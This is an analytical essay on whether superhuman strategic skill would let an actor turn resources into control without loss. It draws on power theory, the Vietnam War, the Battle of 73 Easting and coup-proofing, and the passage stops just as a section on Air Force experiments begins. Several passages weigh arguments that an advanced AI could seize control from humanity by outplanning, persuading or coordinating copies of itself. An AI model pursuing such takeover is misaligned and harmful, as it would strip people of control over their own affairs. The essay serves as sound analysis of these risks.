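# Would superhuman strategic skill remove the losses in turning resources into control?

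## What is lost when resources are turned into control?

In the study of politics, power usually means the ability of one actor to get another to do something it would not otherwise do. States, parties, firms and rebel movements collect *power resources*, which are things they can use to influence others, such as money, weapons, people, information and allies. They hope to use these resources to gain *control*, which means getting specified others to do specified things, or settling an outcome whatever those others do. Resources often produce less control than they seem likely to, and this shortfall is a *conversion loss*.

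A country with vast resources can fail to achieve even a limited goal. In January 1968 North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, with a crew of about eighty. The United States had an enormous nuclear arsenal and the world's largest economy, but it took eleven months to get the crew back, and North Korea still has the ship.

Some conversion losses are *skill-dependent*, meaning that a better plan or better execution would have avoided them with the same resources and aims. Others are *structural* and remain under the best available plan because of other actors' choices or physical facts. *Self-imposed limits* follow from what the actor wants or refuses to do. For example, Washington could have bombed North Korean ports, but it wanted the crew alive and did not want another Korean war. Classifying a real failure is harder than defining these categories and requires a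 separate test.

Arguments that an advanced AI could take control away from people often depend on its skill as a planner. Such an AI might get far more control from modest resources than any government has if most of the losses in turning resources into control depend on skill, but it would face many of the same limits as governments if most of the losses are structural.

### The paradox of unrealized power

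Political scientists were debating these losses long before anyone connected them with AI. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin proposed the label "paradox of unrealized power" for a series of failed predictions. By any count of soldiers and bombs, the United States should have won in Vietnam. Israel influenced American policy far more than its size suggested, and Arab states successfully defied Washington.

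Baldwin compared two explanations for why an actor that seems to have ample resources fails to gain control. The first is that the actor had the means but failed to convert them, through incompetence, timidity or bad luck. The second is that the analyst misjudged what the resources could do. Baldwin likened this to a player who has a great bridge hand but is playing poker. He gave the example of planes loaded with nuclear weapons, which may help to deter a nuclear attack but be useless for rescuing the Pueblo at short notice. More skillful crews would not change that.

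The bungling explanation has a tidy mathematical form. Ray Cline, a former Deputy Director for Intelligence at the CIA, published a formula in 1975 for ranking countries:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

In Cline's formula, P = (C + E + M) × (S + W), P is perceived power, C the "critical mass" of population and territory, E economic capability, M military capability, S strategic purpose and W the will to pursue it. Cline gave American strategy a value of 0.3 and Soviet strategy 0.8, and calculated total power as 35 for the United States and 67.5 for the Soviet Union. Because S + W multiplies all the other terms, a country that doubled it would double its power for every purpose without adding any resources. Anyone who expects superhuman strategic skill to remove conversion losses is assuming that skill multiplies resources in roughly this way.

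Baldwin considered the formula a model of how not to think about power, because it mostly ignores who is trying to get whom to do what. He preferred the bridge-and-poker explanation, partly because an analyst who blames skill and will can put any misjudgment of a country's resources down to clumsy or spineless leaders. Baldwin imagined an analyst who cannot understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and asses' jawbones could have lost World War III, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked commitment. Blaming skill also draws attention away from the target. If A threatens to beat B and B does not give way, an analyst who blames skill will look for a flaw in how A delivered the threat, and may miss that B is a masochist on whom the threat could never have worked.

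These reasons concern how to argue and do not show that bungling is rare. Armies sometimes have good tanks that their crews cannot use. A skilled strategist might also notice that its resources do not suit the contest and look for one that they do suit, but if it changes its aim, it has not achieved the original one. Baldwin's warning about excuses also applies, in reverse, to claims about AI. "A smarter planner would have found a way" is as hard to refute as "the leaders lacked will", unless somebody says what the way was.

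### Control of whom, over what

Baldwin's remedy was to state the *domain* of any claimed power (whom the actor influences) and its *scope* (in what matters). Doing so changes the answers, because being able to deter attacks on one's homeland is different from being able to win over villagers in a distant country. Some resources become liabilities when the scope changes. Baldwin observes that threatening New Haven's voters with nuclear attack is a guaranteed way to lose a mayoral election there. He compares estimating resources to asking whether an architect has enough material, which nobody can answer without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

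The losses in turning resources into control would matter less if politics had an equivalent of money. The owner of an oil field who would rather have a factory can sell one and buy the other, because money gives both a price and every seller accepts it. A government that can deter a nuclear attack has no market in which to trade that ability for, say, the leadership of the Third World. Economists call a resource *fungible* when it exchanges easily for others, and Baldwin claims that political resources as a group are low in fungibility. He allowed that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises should work on more people, in more matters, than most resources do. An AI system might have abundant information, so the point does not count wholly against it. But low fungibility means that a large stock of resources cannot be used for every purpose, and resources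 built up for one purpose may even hinder another. A government that prepares for nuclear war may hurt its chances of getting one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

### Force and threats

Only some ways of getting control need the other side to cooperate. *Brute force* means taking or destroying something without the other side's compliance. Sinking the captured Pueblo at its mooring would have been an example. *Deterrence* prevents an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain, as when a government warns North Korea against seizing a second ship. *Compellence* uses threats to make someone act or give something up, such as the Pueblo. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the term "compellence", held that it is easier to deter than to compel.

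Baldwin thought this close to a truism. Any threat can be worded either way, since deterring a government from keeping a ship is the same as compelling it to hand the ship over. He argued that the difference lies in how likely the outcome was before anyone made a threat. People tend to say "deterrence" when they want to prevent something that was improbable anyway, and "compellence" when they want to bring about something improbable. His example reverses the usual difficulty, because the compellent threat "Breathe or I'll shoot" is easy to obey and the deterrent threat "Don't breathe or I'll shoot" is not.

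If Baldwin is right, the difficulty of making a threat work depends in large part on what the target would have done anyway, which the strategist did not choose. Under either label, the person threatened still makes the final decision, so the strategist has to work through that person's fears and values. Brute force does not depend on the target's decision, but it requires the physical capacity to impose the result.

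### Strategic skill without new weapons

*Strategic competence* is skill in choosing and carrying out plans with given resources, information and time. A superhuman strategist would reliably do this better than the best human leaders and their staffs, given the same army, treasury, reports and number of days. It might find moves nobody else had considered, and it would make fewer mistakes.

Inventing new means is a separate ability from strategic skill. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of AI, lists superhuman strategising and the development of new technologies as separate items among the things an AI might do in a conflict with humanity. The two are harder to separate in practice, since one system could have both abilities. Still, if an AI won with a weapon that nobody else had, it would have changed the resources available to it, so its victory would be poor evidence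 of how much anyone could have won with the original ones.

Invention also seems to depend less on any single mind. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that an entity somewhat smarter than one person should not expect to outdo an organised society at making weapons. Her argument concerns moderately superhuman systems, and she accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a great many people could make great progress.

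### When intelligence means power by definition

In a well-known definition, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Anyone who can do this, including in environments where other people object, has power. So asking whether a superintelligent AI would get control amounts to asking whether a system that achieves its goals would achieve its goals. The answer is yes by definition, without any evidence from wars or elections.

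Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, describes making this mistake in a conversation (Patel, 2026, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*). He had offered much the same definition of intelligence, and the other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by that measure, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as facility with abstract concepts, avoids this conclusion, but then the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

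Patel himself thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as *legitimate*, meaning entitled to their obedience. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead our intuitions because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He also cites the economist Garett Jones's observation that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how the nation fares. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

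Part of Patel's case is that developers train AI systems to be better at coding and other paid work, and he sees no strong correlation between those skills and power. But he grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, so the current focus of training offers no lasting protection. His claim about authority is more fundamental, because skill doesn't give anyone authority until other people grant it. Whether a sufficiently good persuader could talk them into granting it is an empirical question.

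The comparisons between individuals are weaker evidence than Patel takes them to be. One of his readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Gaining extreme power may depend on charisma and a taste for risk and still require a good deal of intelligence. Humans might also be too alike for the comparison to reveal much, although Grace doubts this. By her rough figures, the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points above random play. That suggests a wide human range, at least in chess, though chess is the kind of game Patel distrusts.

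The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), go further and call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They propose separating a system's capability, or how well it performs, from its power, or how much it is in a position to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so no system can remove them by improving its own technical design. They write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, which makes the claim partly a recommendation. An organisation can loosen these limits itself by giving an AI control of its bank accounts and the right to give orders.

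### The chimpanzee argument

On the other side, AISafety.info argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Chimpanzees are stronger, but they would lose even if they all banded together against an equal number of humans. A superintelligence could beat humanity for similar reasons, even if nobody can say how, just as a spectator who can't predict Magnus Carlsen's moves can still predict that he will win. The argument requires a space of possible strategies large enough to hold surprising ones, and the website considers the real world complex enough for that. It defines intelligence broadly, as any traits that go into making effective decisions, but the definition doesn't make the argument circular, because a good decision can still fail.

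Grace disputes the history, arguing that humans are powerful largely because they share small discoveries, accumulate them over generations, and coordinate in large numbers. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of the intelligence behind Bob's comfort belonged to other people. Without those accumulated discoveries, Grace writes, raw human intellect yields "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She adds that intelligence does not reliably bring dominance in the rest of nature either, since elephants do not rule gnats.

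That correction may not help humanity much. If culture and cooperation won the contest, AI systems could have both, and Grace's best guess is that they would absorb shared knowledge and coordinate better than humans do. One reader of Patel's essay objected that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer memories between the copies. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagined thousands of cooperating instances that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Neither commenter offers evidence that such a collective would stay united, but Grace's account of human success doesn't rule it out.

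Her remaining doubt is whether people would let an AI put society's accumulated knowledge to use. What a person can do with that knowledge depends on whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them, and people could refuse all of this to an AI. Chimpanzees had no such choice, because humans can cage them and clear their forests without their cooperation. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence about getting others to carry out specified tasks than about control by brute force, and an AI would need others to carry out tasks for as long as it depended on people to keep its power stations running.

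## How can a failure of skill be told from a structural one?

One way to classify a failure is to imagine the best possible planner making the decisions with the same resources, aims and opponent. Any loss that this planner would have avoided was due to a lack of skill.

Holding the opponent fixed means giving it the same resources, aims and determination, while leaving it free to respond to the new plan. An analyst who also freezes the opponent's moves will nearly always find a way to win, just as anyone could win a recorded chess game by changing their own moves while the other side's stayed the same. The imagined planner gets only the information and time that the real one had, because with more of either it could do better without being more skilled.

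The loss that remains can have several causes. Suppose a government's resources seemed to promise an amount of control P, and it got only A. Let B be the most that the best planner could have got with the same means and under the same restrictions. Let C be the most that planner could have got if the government had dropped its own restrictions, and D the most if it had also had means that it lacked. The loss then breaks into four parts:

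P − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) + (P − D)

Here B − A is the loss that depends on skill, C − B is the loss from self-imposed limits, D − C is the loss that only new means would remove, and P − D is the loss that other actors or physics would still cause.

| Kind of loss | What would remove it | Example from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-dependent | A better plan, or better execution, with the same means | American advisers went home soon after learning their jobs |
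| Needs new means | A weapon or tool that the actor lacks | Unguided bombs kept failing to destroy an important bridge |
| Self-imposed | Different aims, or dropping a refusal | Washington would not destroy North Vietnam outright |
| Structural | Different choices by other actors, or different physical facts | Hanoi kept replacing the soldiers it lost |

Strictly, a loss that takes new means to remove is also structural, because no plan using the existing means can remove it. The table lists it separately because an inventor might be able to remove it when a strategist could not.

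Nobody can measure these quantities in a real war, and the split can depend on the order in which one lifts the limits. If a bridge falls only when a president permits the attack and the air force has accurate bombs, the whole effect is attributed to whichever change is made second. P is also an estimate, and it may be too high, as Baldwin warned.

### The United States in Vietnam

All four kinds of loss occurred in the Vietnam War. The United States helped pay for France's war against communist-led rebels in Vietnam, and after 1954 it backed South Vietnam's non-communist government in the capital, Saigon. That government fought the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents whom the North Vietnamese government in Hanoi directed and later reinforced with its own army. American combat troops arrived in 1965 and numbered almost 550,000 at their peak. The United States had spent over $150 billion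 by 1972, but North Vietnam captured Saigon in 1975.

Robert Komer, a senior official in the American war effort in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, tried to explain why such large resources had achieved so little. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, Komer (1972) blames much of this failure on how the American and South Vietnamese governments worked. He had an interest in the answer, because he had championed *pacification*, the effort to protect villages and win them over to Saigon, and thought it had come too late. He admits that it is hard to be objective about one's own performance.

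General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, was fighting a war of attrition, which shrinks the enemy's army only if it loses soldiers faster than it gains them. But the enemy largely controlled both rates. Its units could avoid battle or retreat to sanctuaries when losses ran high, and it could recruit in the South and send more men from the North. The American command later accepted that enemy strength had grown by 42,000 in 1966. In May 1967, Pentagon analysts who had studied small-unit engagements concluded that the number of American troops had little effect on how many soldiers the enemy lost each month.

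Commanders measured progress by body counts and by the ratio of enemy dead to their own. The effects of bombs and shells were harder to count, so they tended to judge air and artillery units by how much those units fired, which encouraged more firing. Commanders could not tell from these measures whether the enemy was running out of men.

Attrition was a failure of skill if the same army could have done better with another plan. The best evidence that it could have is *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin. American planners targeted air strikes with an algorithm that rounded its scores, so two places with nearly identical scores could receive different amounts of bombing. Dell and Querubin compared such places and found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They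 also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions, one where the strategy was overwhelming firepower and one where it was to win people over. The firepower strategy plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans and Saigon.

This is about as close as history comes to changing the strategist within the same war. It suggests that B was higher than A but does not show that B was high enough to save South Vietnam. Dell and Querubin note in a brief on their study that their results cannot even establish whether the gentler approach served American objectives better than staying out would have.

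Short tours of duty are a clearer case of lost skill. Most American soldiers served in Vietnam for twelve months, and most officers in combat commands held them for only six. Komer thought the damage was especially serious in intelligence and advisory work, where people left almost as soon as they had learned their jobs. John Vann, a long-serving American adviser, complained that the United States had one year's experience twelve times over. The army defended the system as fair to soldiers and good for morale, and it wanted to give as many career officers as possible some experience of war. Keeping draftees longer might have reduced political support at home. But the army could have kept its career advisers and intelligence officers in place longer without extending draftees' tours, so it could have avoided at least that part of the loss with the same people.

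Removing other losses did require new means. From 1965 American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times without destroying it. They brought it down in 1972 with laser-guided bombs, though North Vietnam restored it the following year. Laser-guided bombs scored direct hits in Vietnam nearly half the time, compared with 5.5 percent for missions with unguided bombs.

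The United States could also destroy targets in North Vietnam without changing Hanoi's policy. In 1966 American aircraft hit the North's main fuel depots and sharply reduced its storage capacity, but Komer reports no significant fall in the North's ability to support the war in the South. The Americans flew 148,000 sorties against the North that year, and Soviet and Chinese aid largely made up for the damage. Hanoi's resolve, or willingness to bear losses, was a structural limit on what threats could achieve, because the decision to stop fighting was Hanoi's.

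According to a Small Wars Journal survey of books on the Vietnam War, Admiral U.S.G. Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, claimed that a truly strategic air campaign could have ended the North's physical capacity to continue, making Hanoi's resolve irrelevant. That would have been brute force, and its success would have depended on Hanoi's supplies rather than its will. The campaign would have had to destroy or cut off whatever Moscow and Beijing sent, and Washington would have had to lift its restrictions on targets.

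Washington imposed those restrictions partly because it feared bringing China into the war. China had sent armies into Korea in 1950 as American-led forces approached its border. Washington could have ordered heavier attacks at any time, but Beijing would have decided whether to respond by entering the war. The limit was structural if China would have entered, because lifting the restrictions would then have replaced one loss with another. If China would have stayed out, Washington gave up options unnecessarily. In 1972 President Nixon bombed North Vietnam with fewer restrictions and mined its main port, and China did not intervene. But Nixon had visited Beijing that February, so China's restraint in 1972 is poor evidence of what it would have done in 1965.

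The weakness of the Saigon government is the hardest case to classify as a failure of skill or a structural one. Komer thought the incapacity of the governments Washington backed may have been the greatest single constraint on it. They wasted American aid, and they used their weakness to pressure Washington more effectively than it used its strength to pressure them. A threat to cut off aid was hard to believe while Americans were fighting to keep the same government from falling. *Foreign Policy and the Complexities of Corruption*, an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, describes corruption as integral to South Vietnam's political system. It cites a CIA analysis of the contradiction in American aims, which were to reform the government and win over the peasants without disturbing the social and economic order the French had left behind.

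Komer could not decide, even in hindsight, how much of this failure came from an intractable problem and how much from American handling of it. The Saigon government improved after the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns. It mobilised more men and removed some poor commanders. By official ratings, 59 percent of the population lived in at least "relatively secure" areas in March 1968, and over 96 percent did at the end of 1971. Spending on pacification rose from under $600 million in 1966 to about $1.5 billion in 1970.

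Those figures make it hard to call Saigon's weakness wholly structural, though Komer concedes that the rating system had many flaws and that pacification was only one possible cause of the improvement. The communists had lost huge numbers of fighters in 1968, a coup in Cambodia had diverted Hanoi's forces, and American and South Vietnamese troops had driven the larger enemy units away from most populated areas.

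### Could a better strategy have won?

In *Revisionism as a Substitute for Victory* (2018), the historian Mark Atwood Lawrence writes that nearly every academic expert on the Vietnam War thinks no American decision could have won it without unreasonable sacrifice. He cites Saigon's deficiencies, the scale of Chinese and Soviet support, and Hanoi's determination to reunify the country. The only exceptions are methods he considers absurd, such as occupying South Vietnam indefinitely or destroying the North completely. In the sorting test, C might have been high enough for victory, but only if Washington had been willing to do things it had good reasons to refuse.

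Historians who think the United States could have won in Vietnam disagree about how. Mark Moyar blames the American-backed coup of 1963 against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. Max Boot thinks Washington should have listened to Edward Lansdale, an American adviser who wanted to build popular support for Saigon. Colonel Harry Summers argued for more conventional force, to cut the South off from the North, while Andrew Krepinevich, another army officer, argued that the army had relied on conventional force too much. "A better strategy" could therefore mean any of several incompatible plans, and the United States tried none of them from start to finish. The disagreement does not prove that every alternative would have failed, since some wars can be won in more than one way.

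Pacification in Vietnam after 1968 is the closest thing to a test. Lewis Sorley's *A Better War* argues that the Americans and South Vietnamese were then winning on the ground while politicians lost the war, and a review from the Ashbrook Center, *The Vietnam War*, finds the argument persuasive. Lawrence accepts that American forces fought better after 1968, but not that they fought decisively better. The military historian Gian Gentile, in his review *The Better War That Never Was*, denies that the right general would have brought victory. In another passage of the review, reproduced by Small Wars Journal, he faults Westmoreland for failing to see that the war could not be won without greater sacrifices than Americans would accept.

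Historians disagree about how much even the written alternatives differed from Westmoreland's plan. In 1966 a group of mostly young officers wrote a study called PROVN for the army's chief of staff. Komer describes it as a blueprint for putting village security and political reform ahead of the war against large enemy units. *Learning to Forget*, a history of American counterinsurgency doctrine, reports that Krepinevich and John Nagl saw in PROVN a strategy that could have won. But the book also cites later work by Dale Andrade and Andrew Birtle, who found that PROVN firmly endorsed attrition. If they are right, some of the army's best-known internal critics would have kept much of Westmoreland's plan.

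The academic consensus is strong evidence that the Vietnam War could not have been won easily, but it may be weaker evidence about particular military plans. According to *Vietnam*, a critical essay from the National Association of Scholars, historians of the war tend to study culture and politics and avoid strategy and warfare. The evidence supports the claim that greater skill would have avoided fairly large losses of lives, money and control. It gives much less support to the claim that avoiding them would have kept South Vietnam independent.

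Some of what looks like bad generalship may not have been the generals' choice. In *The Myth of Military Myopia*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley asks why rich democracies keep fighting insurgents with expensive firepower despite many chances to learn better. One possibility he considers is that domestic politics makes it easier for them to spend money than to risk soldiers' lives. A brilliant commander who took over in Vietnam in 1965 would have answered to the same voters. If those voters would not have tolerated a slower war with more soldiers in the villages, that better plan was never available, and not using it was not a failure of skill.

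### Judging strategy after the fact

People who sort the failures in Vietnam know how the war ended but haven't seen how it would have gone under a better strategist. Komer argued at length for pacification but still called its success a historical "if". In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), almost seven years before the war ended, the defence analyst Albert Wohlstetter warned that the "lessons" people drew might turn out to be the worst of Vietnam's disasters.

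Hindsight also has political uses. Lawrence traces how the idea of a squandered victory helped Nixon, Reagan and George W. Bush portray their opponents as weak or argue for a freer use of force. In a 1985 poll, three in five Americans said the United States could have won if its commanders had been able to fight as they saw fit. A politician's motive for repeating an argument doesn't make it false, but it helps explain how the argument can become popular without new evidence.

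A partial remedy is to look for mistakes that people identified before they knew the outcome. The Pentagon's warnings about attrition qualify, because the analysts worked from reports that Westmoreland could have used. Wrong warnings have to be counted too, because counting only the accurate ones would exaggerate how much a good strategist could have known. After Tet, analysts in the same Pentagon office wrote that the offensive had apparently ended pacification for good, but within a year the programme was expanding rapidly.

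The choice of which wars to fight distorts the record further. Suppose there are 100 possible wars, of which 50 are hopeless for anyone. A poor strategist fights all 100 and wins 30. A good one recognises the hopeless wars, fights the other 50 and wins 40. Their success rates are 30 percent and 80 percent, but the good strategist has won only ten more wars, and none of the hopeless ones. An AI that chose its contests well could have a nearly perfect record for the same reason, and that record would be little evidence of how it would have done in the contests it avoided.

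### Choosing a different aim

A skilled strategist can sometimes get around a structural limit by changing the goal. The United States had no acceptable way to force North Korea to return the Pueblo and its crew, so it settled for the crew alone, whom North Korea was willing to release in exchange for a signed confession of spying. The American negotiator publicly disowned the confession just before he signed it.

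Whether the American failure in Vietnam was one of skill or structure depends on how one describes the aim. If it was to keep South Vietnam non-communist, any strategist had to deal with Saigon's weakness and Hanoi's resolve. But in 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, put 70 percent of the American purpose down to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor. A strategist trying to protect that reputation might have looked for an early settlement, or put the same effort into supporting an ally with a stronger government. It is uncertain whether either would have worked, since other allies were watching how Washington treated Saigon.

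In the sorting test, any gain in reputation counts separately from the loss of South Vietnam and cannot cancel it. Otherwise a planner that was flexible enough about its goals could never fail, because it could redefine success as whatever it got.

Staying out of the war would have saved more than 58,000 American lives and most of the $150 billion. The United States could have used the troops and money elsewhere, perhaps in a contest that suited them better. But staying out would not have given it control over who governed South Vietnam. The South Vietnamese government was close to collapse when American combat troops arrived in 1965, and without them North Vietnam would probably have won sooner.

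## Which losses come from poor doctrine and bad organisation?

Armies with similar weapons and numbers can get very different results in battle. Some of the difference comes from *doctrine*, the fighting methods an army teaches. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that these methods have mattered more than technology or numbers in large land wars since 1917. He finds that population, military spending and troop numbers predict the winner little better than chance.

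By 1914 guns and artillery had become so deadly that soldiers who crossed open ground in large groups were likely to die. Over the next four years the armies on the Western Front worked out ways to reduce their exposure. Biddle calls these methods the *modern system*. Soldiers use the terrain for cover, spread out, and move in small groups whose leaders make their own decisions. Some fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others advance. Infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft make up for one another's weaknesses, a practice soldiers call *combined arms*. On a larger scale, defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves, so an attacker who breaks through the first line meets another.

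Biddle examines two offensives whose results did not match the balance of weapons and numbers. In March 1918 the Germans attacked the British on the Somme with few tanks and only a limited advantage in numbers. They used the new methods to break through a shallow defence, but could not turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory. In July 1944 the British attacked in Normandy with massed tanks, heavy air support and superior numbers. Their tanks advanced on a narrow, exposed front and coordinated poorly with the other arms, and the attack failed against German defenders who had hidden their positions and kept large reserves.

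These were different armies in different years, so they differed in many ways besides doctrine. A battle that analysts could re-run in a computer simulation gives a cleaner comparison.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991, during the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in the desert near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqi force was larger and was defending positions it had prepared. It lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. The Americans probably destroyed a second one themselves by mistake.

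*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) argues that better technology alone did not decide the tank battles of the 1991 Gulf War. The US Marines fought in 1960s tanks, without the army's thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units in the newest tanks almost always lose to a well-drilled American force that plays an enemy with Iraqi-style tanks.

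The Republican Guard made serious mistakes. Its crews piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in below ground level. The piles could not stop a tank round, and on flat desert the Americans could see them from thousands of metres away and knew where to shoot. Observers ahead of the main position sent no warning, and nobody took their silence as a sign of attack. Weeks of bombing had taught many crews to stay out of their vehicles, so some of them ran for the air-raid shelters when the American tanks opened fire.

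The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, and the US Army reconstructed the battle in a computer, down to each vehicle's movements, and reran it with changes.

| Iraqi handling | American handling and technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor positions, warning | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Good positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
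| Good positions, warning | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, warning | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Full technology, but a strung-out advance | More than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi errors raised American losses from two vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 percent of the force, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. Iraq would not have needed new weapons to correct them, since soldiers can dig pits by hand and an observer can raise the alarm with one word over the radio.

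Correcting only one error made almost no difference while the Americans kept all their technology. Thermal sights let American gunners see through that day's sandstorm, but a tank in a proper pit stays out of sight until its own crew spots a target, so the fight begins at much shorter range. But a crew that has had no warning may not be in the tank when the fight begins. An Iraqi commander who corrected only one of these mistakes might therefore have concluded that his army was beyond help.

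Skill multiplied the value of equipment here, much as in Cline's formula, but the size of the multiplier depended on the enemy. American technology was devastating against an army that made two mistakes and far less effective against one that made neither. Biddle points out that no country controls how skilled its opponents are. A brilliant planner with excellent weapons would therefore gain most against badly run armies, and anyone judging it by those victories would overestimate how well it would do against good ones.

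Biddle grants that a simulation is less realistic than observing real events. This one also measures the outcome by counting vehicles, whereas the Iraqi force's task was to keep a line of retreat open for the rest of the army. Three heavy divisions were following the American cavalry, so an Iraqi brigade that fought well might still have failed at that task. The simulation also gave the Iraqis better habits instantly, but in a real army thousands of people have to learn them, and the government has to want them to.

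### Why some rulers keep their armies weak

Some governments do not want their soldiers to learn the modern system. Biddle mentions several obstacles, including that defence in depth means giving up territory, that conscripts may serve too briefly to learn much, and that authoritarian rulers have reason to fear junior officers who act on their own initiative. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge builds a theory of military effectiveness around this fear in *The Dictator's Army* (2015).

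Talmadge looks at how armies promote officers, train, give orders and share information. An army preparing for a conventional war promotes its best officers, trains them hard in large exercises, lets field commanders make decisions, and encourages officers to talk to one another. Each of these practices would also help officers overthrow the government, so a ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers and sidelines talented ones. He restricts exercises, especially near the capital, keeps decisions at the top, and discourages officers from communicating. Political scientists call such measures *coup-proofing*.

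*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) applies the theory to Vietnam. Komer could not decide how much of Saigon's weakness anyone could have fixed. Saigon's rulers had good reason to fear their officers. In 1954 the head of the army boasted that he could start a coup against Ngo Dinh Diem by picking up the telephone. The military tried to overthrow Diem in 1960, two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and a coup succeeded in 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, the general who later became president, had taken part in coup plotting himself.

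The army that these men built fought badly, but it was hard to use in a coup. In 1957 the chief American adviser complained that officers who performed well lost their posts. Diem bypassed the general staff and sent orders straight from the palace to corps and division commanders. He and Thieu also kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, so that a president could call on one force if another rebelled. Diem had so many informers among the senior staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their staffs. Although the country had the facilities and the Americans had made training a top priority, two-thirds of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training at all in the first half of 1969, and only 4 percent trained for a month or more.

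A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a ruler with a well-trained army has a 10 percent chance of losing power to a foreign enemy and a 20 percent chance of losing it to his own officers. If he keeps the army weak, the chances become 20 percent and 5 percent. Assuming the two dangers are independent, his chances of surviving both are:

Strong army: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

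Weak army: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

The ruler is safer with the weak army, even though it doubles his risk of defeat abroad. Talmadge thinks rulers will almost always put preventing coups first because coups happen so fast. A government usually has time to respond to an insurgency or a distant invasion, but a leader who underestimates the threat of a coup can rarely correct the mistake.

The officers could promise never to use their skills against the ruler, but nobody could hold them to it once they had the skills. This is a *commitment problem*, where a bargain fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it. Better military advice doesn't solve it. A superhuman American adviser could have shown Thieu how to build a better army, and Thieu would still have had a reason to refuse. He accepted a weaker army in order to stay in office, and Washington faced that choice as a structural limit.

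North Vietnam is a good comparison for South Vietnam because both were poor, rural, authoritarian and newly free of French rule, and politicians interfered just as much in both armies. But a single well-organised party ran the North and faced almost no risk of a coup, and it promoted and trained its soldiers for conventional war. The two countries also differed in other ways. For example, the South had American protection and could expect more of it when its army did badly, so it had less reason to improve.

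The South's 1st Division is stronger evidence, because it had the same government and ally as the rest of the South's army. It was stationed near the northern border, where the conventional threat was greatest, and was too far from Saigon to be of much use in a coup. Talmadge finds that it adopted practices much like those of the North Vietnamese army. The government could evidently run a competent division when it had little fear that the division would be used in a coup.

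Greater strategic skill could still have prevented some of the losses from coup-proofing. Talmadge treats rational rulers as a useful baseline but accepts that real ones misjudge threats. She counts the Soviet army of 1937 to 1941 among the coup-proofed armies, and notes that Stalin pushed it towards conventional practices as the war went on and Germany became the greater danger. A better judge of threats might have done so before the German invasion. A ruler can also set up a separate force to guard against the army. Talmadge cites research by Erica De Bruin, which found that such forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed but do not reduce their number. Talmadge doubts that a frightened ruler would rely on such a force alone, but a very good strategist might find a way to keep the ruler as safe while weakening the army less.

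Talmadge also lists Iraq's army as coup-proofed under much of Saddam Hussein's rule. The Iraqi observers at 73 Easting may therefore have stayed silent for political reasons, although Biddle's simulation cannot show why anyone made the mistakes. If the reasons were political, a better manual alone would not have corrected the mistakes.

### Machine-made battle plans

Coup-proofing is hard to fix with better planning, but many armies also lose time and make errors for reasons that no ruler intended. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, known as the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on whether software could help reduce these delays and errors.

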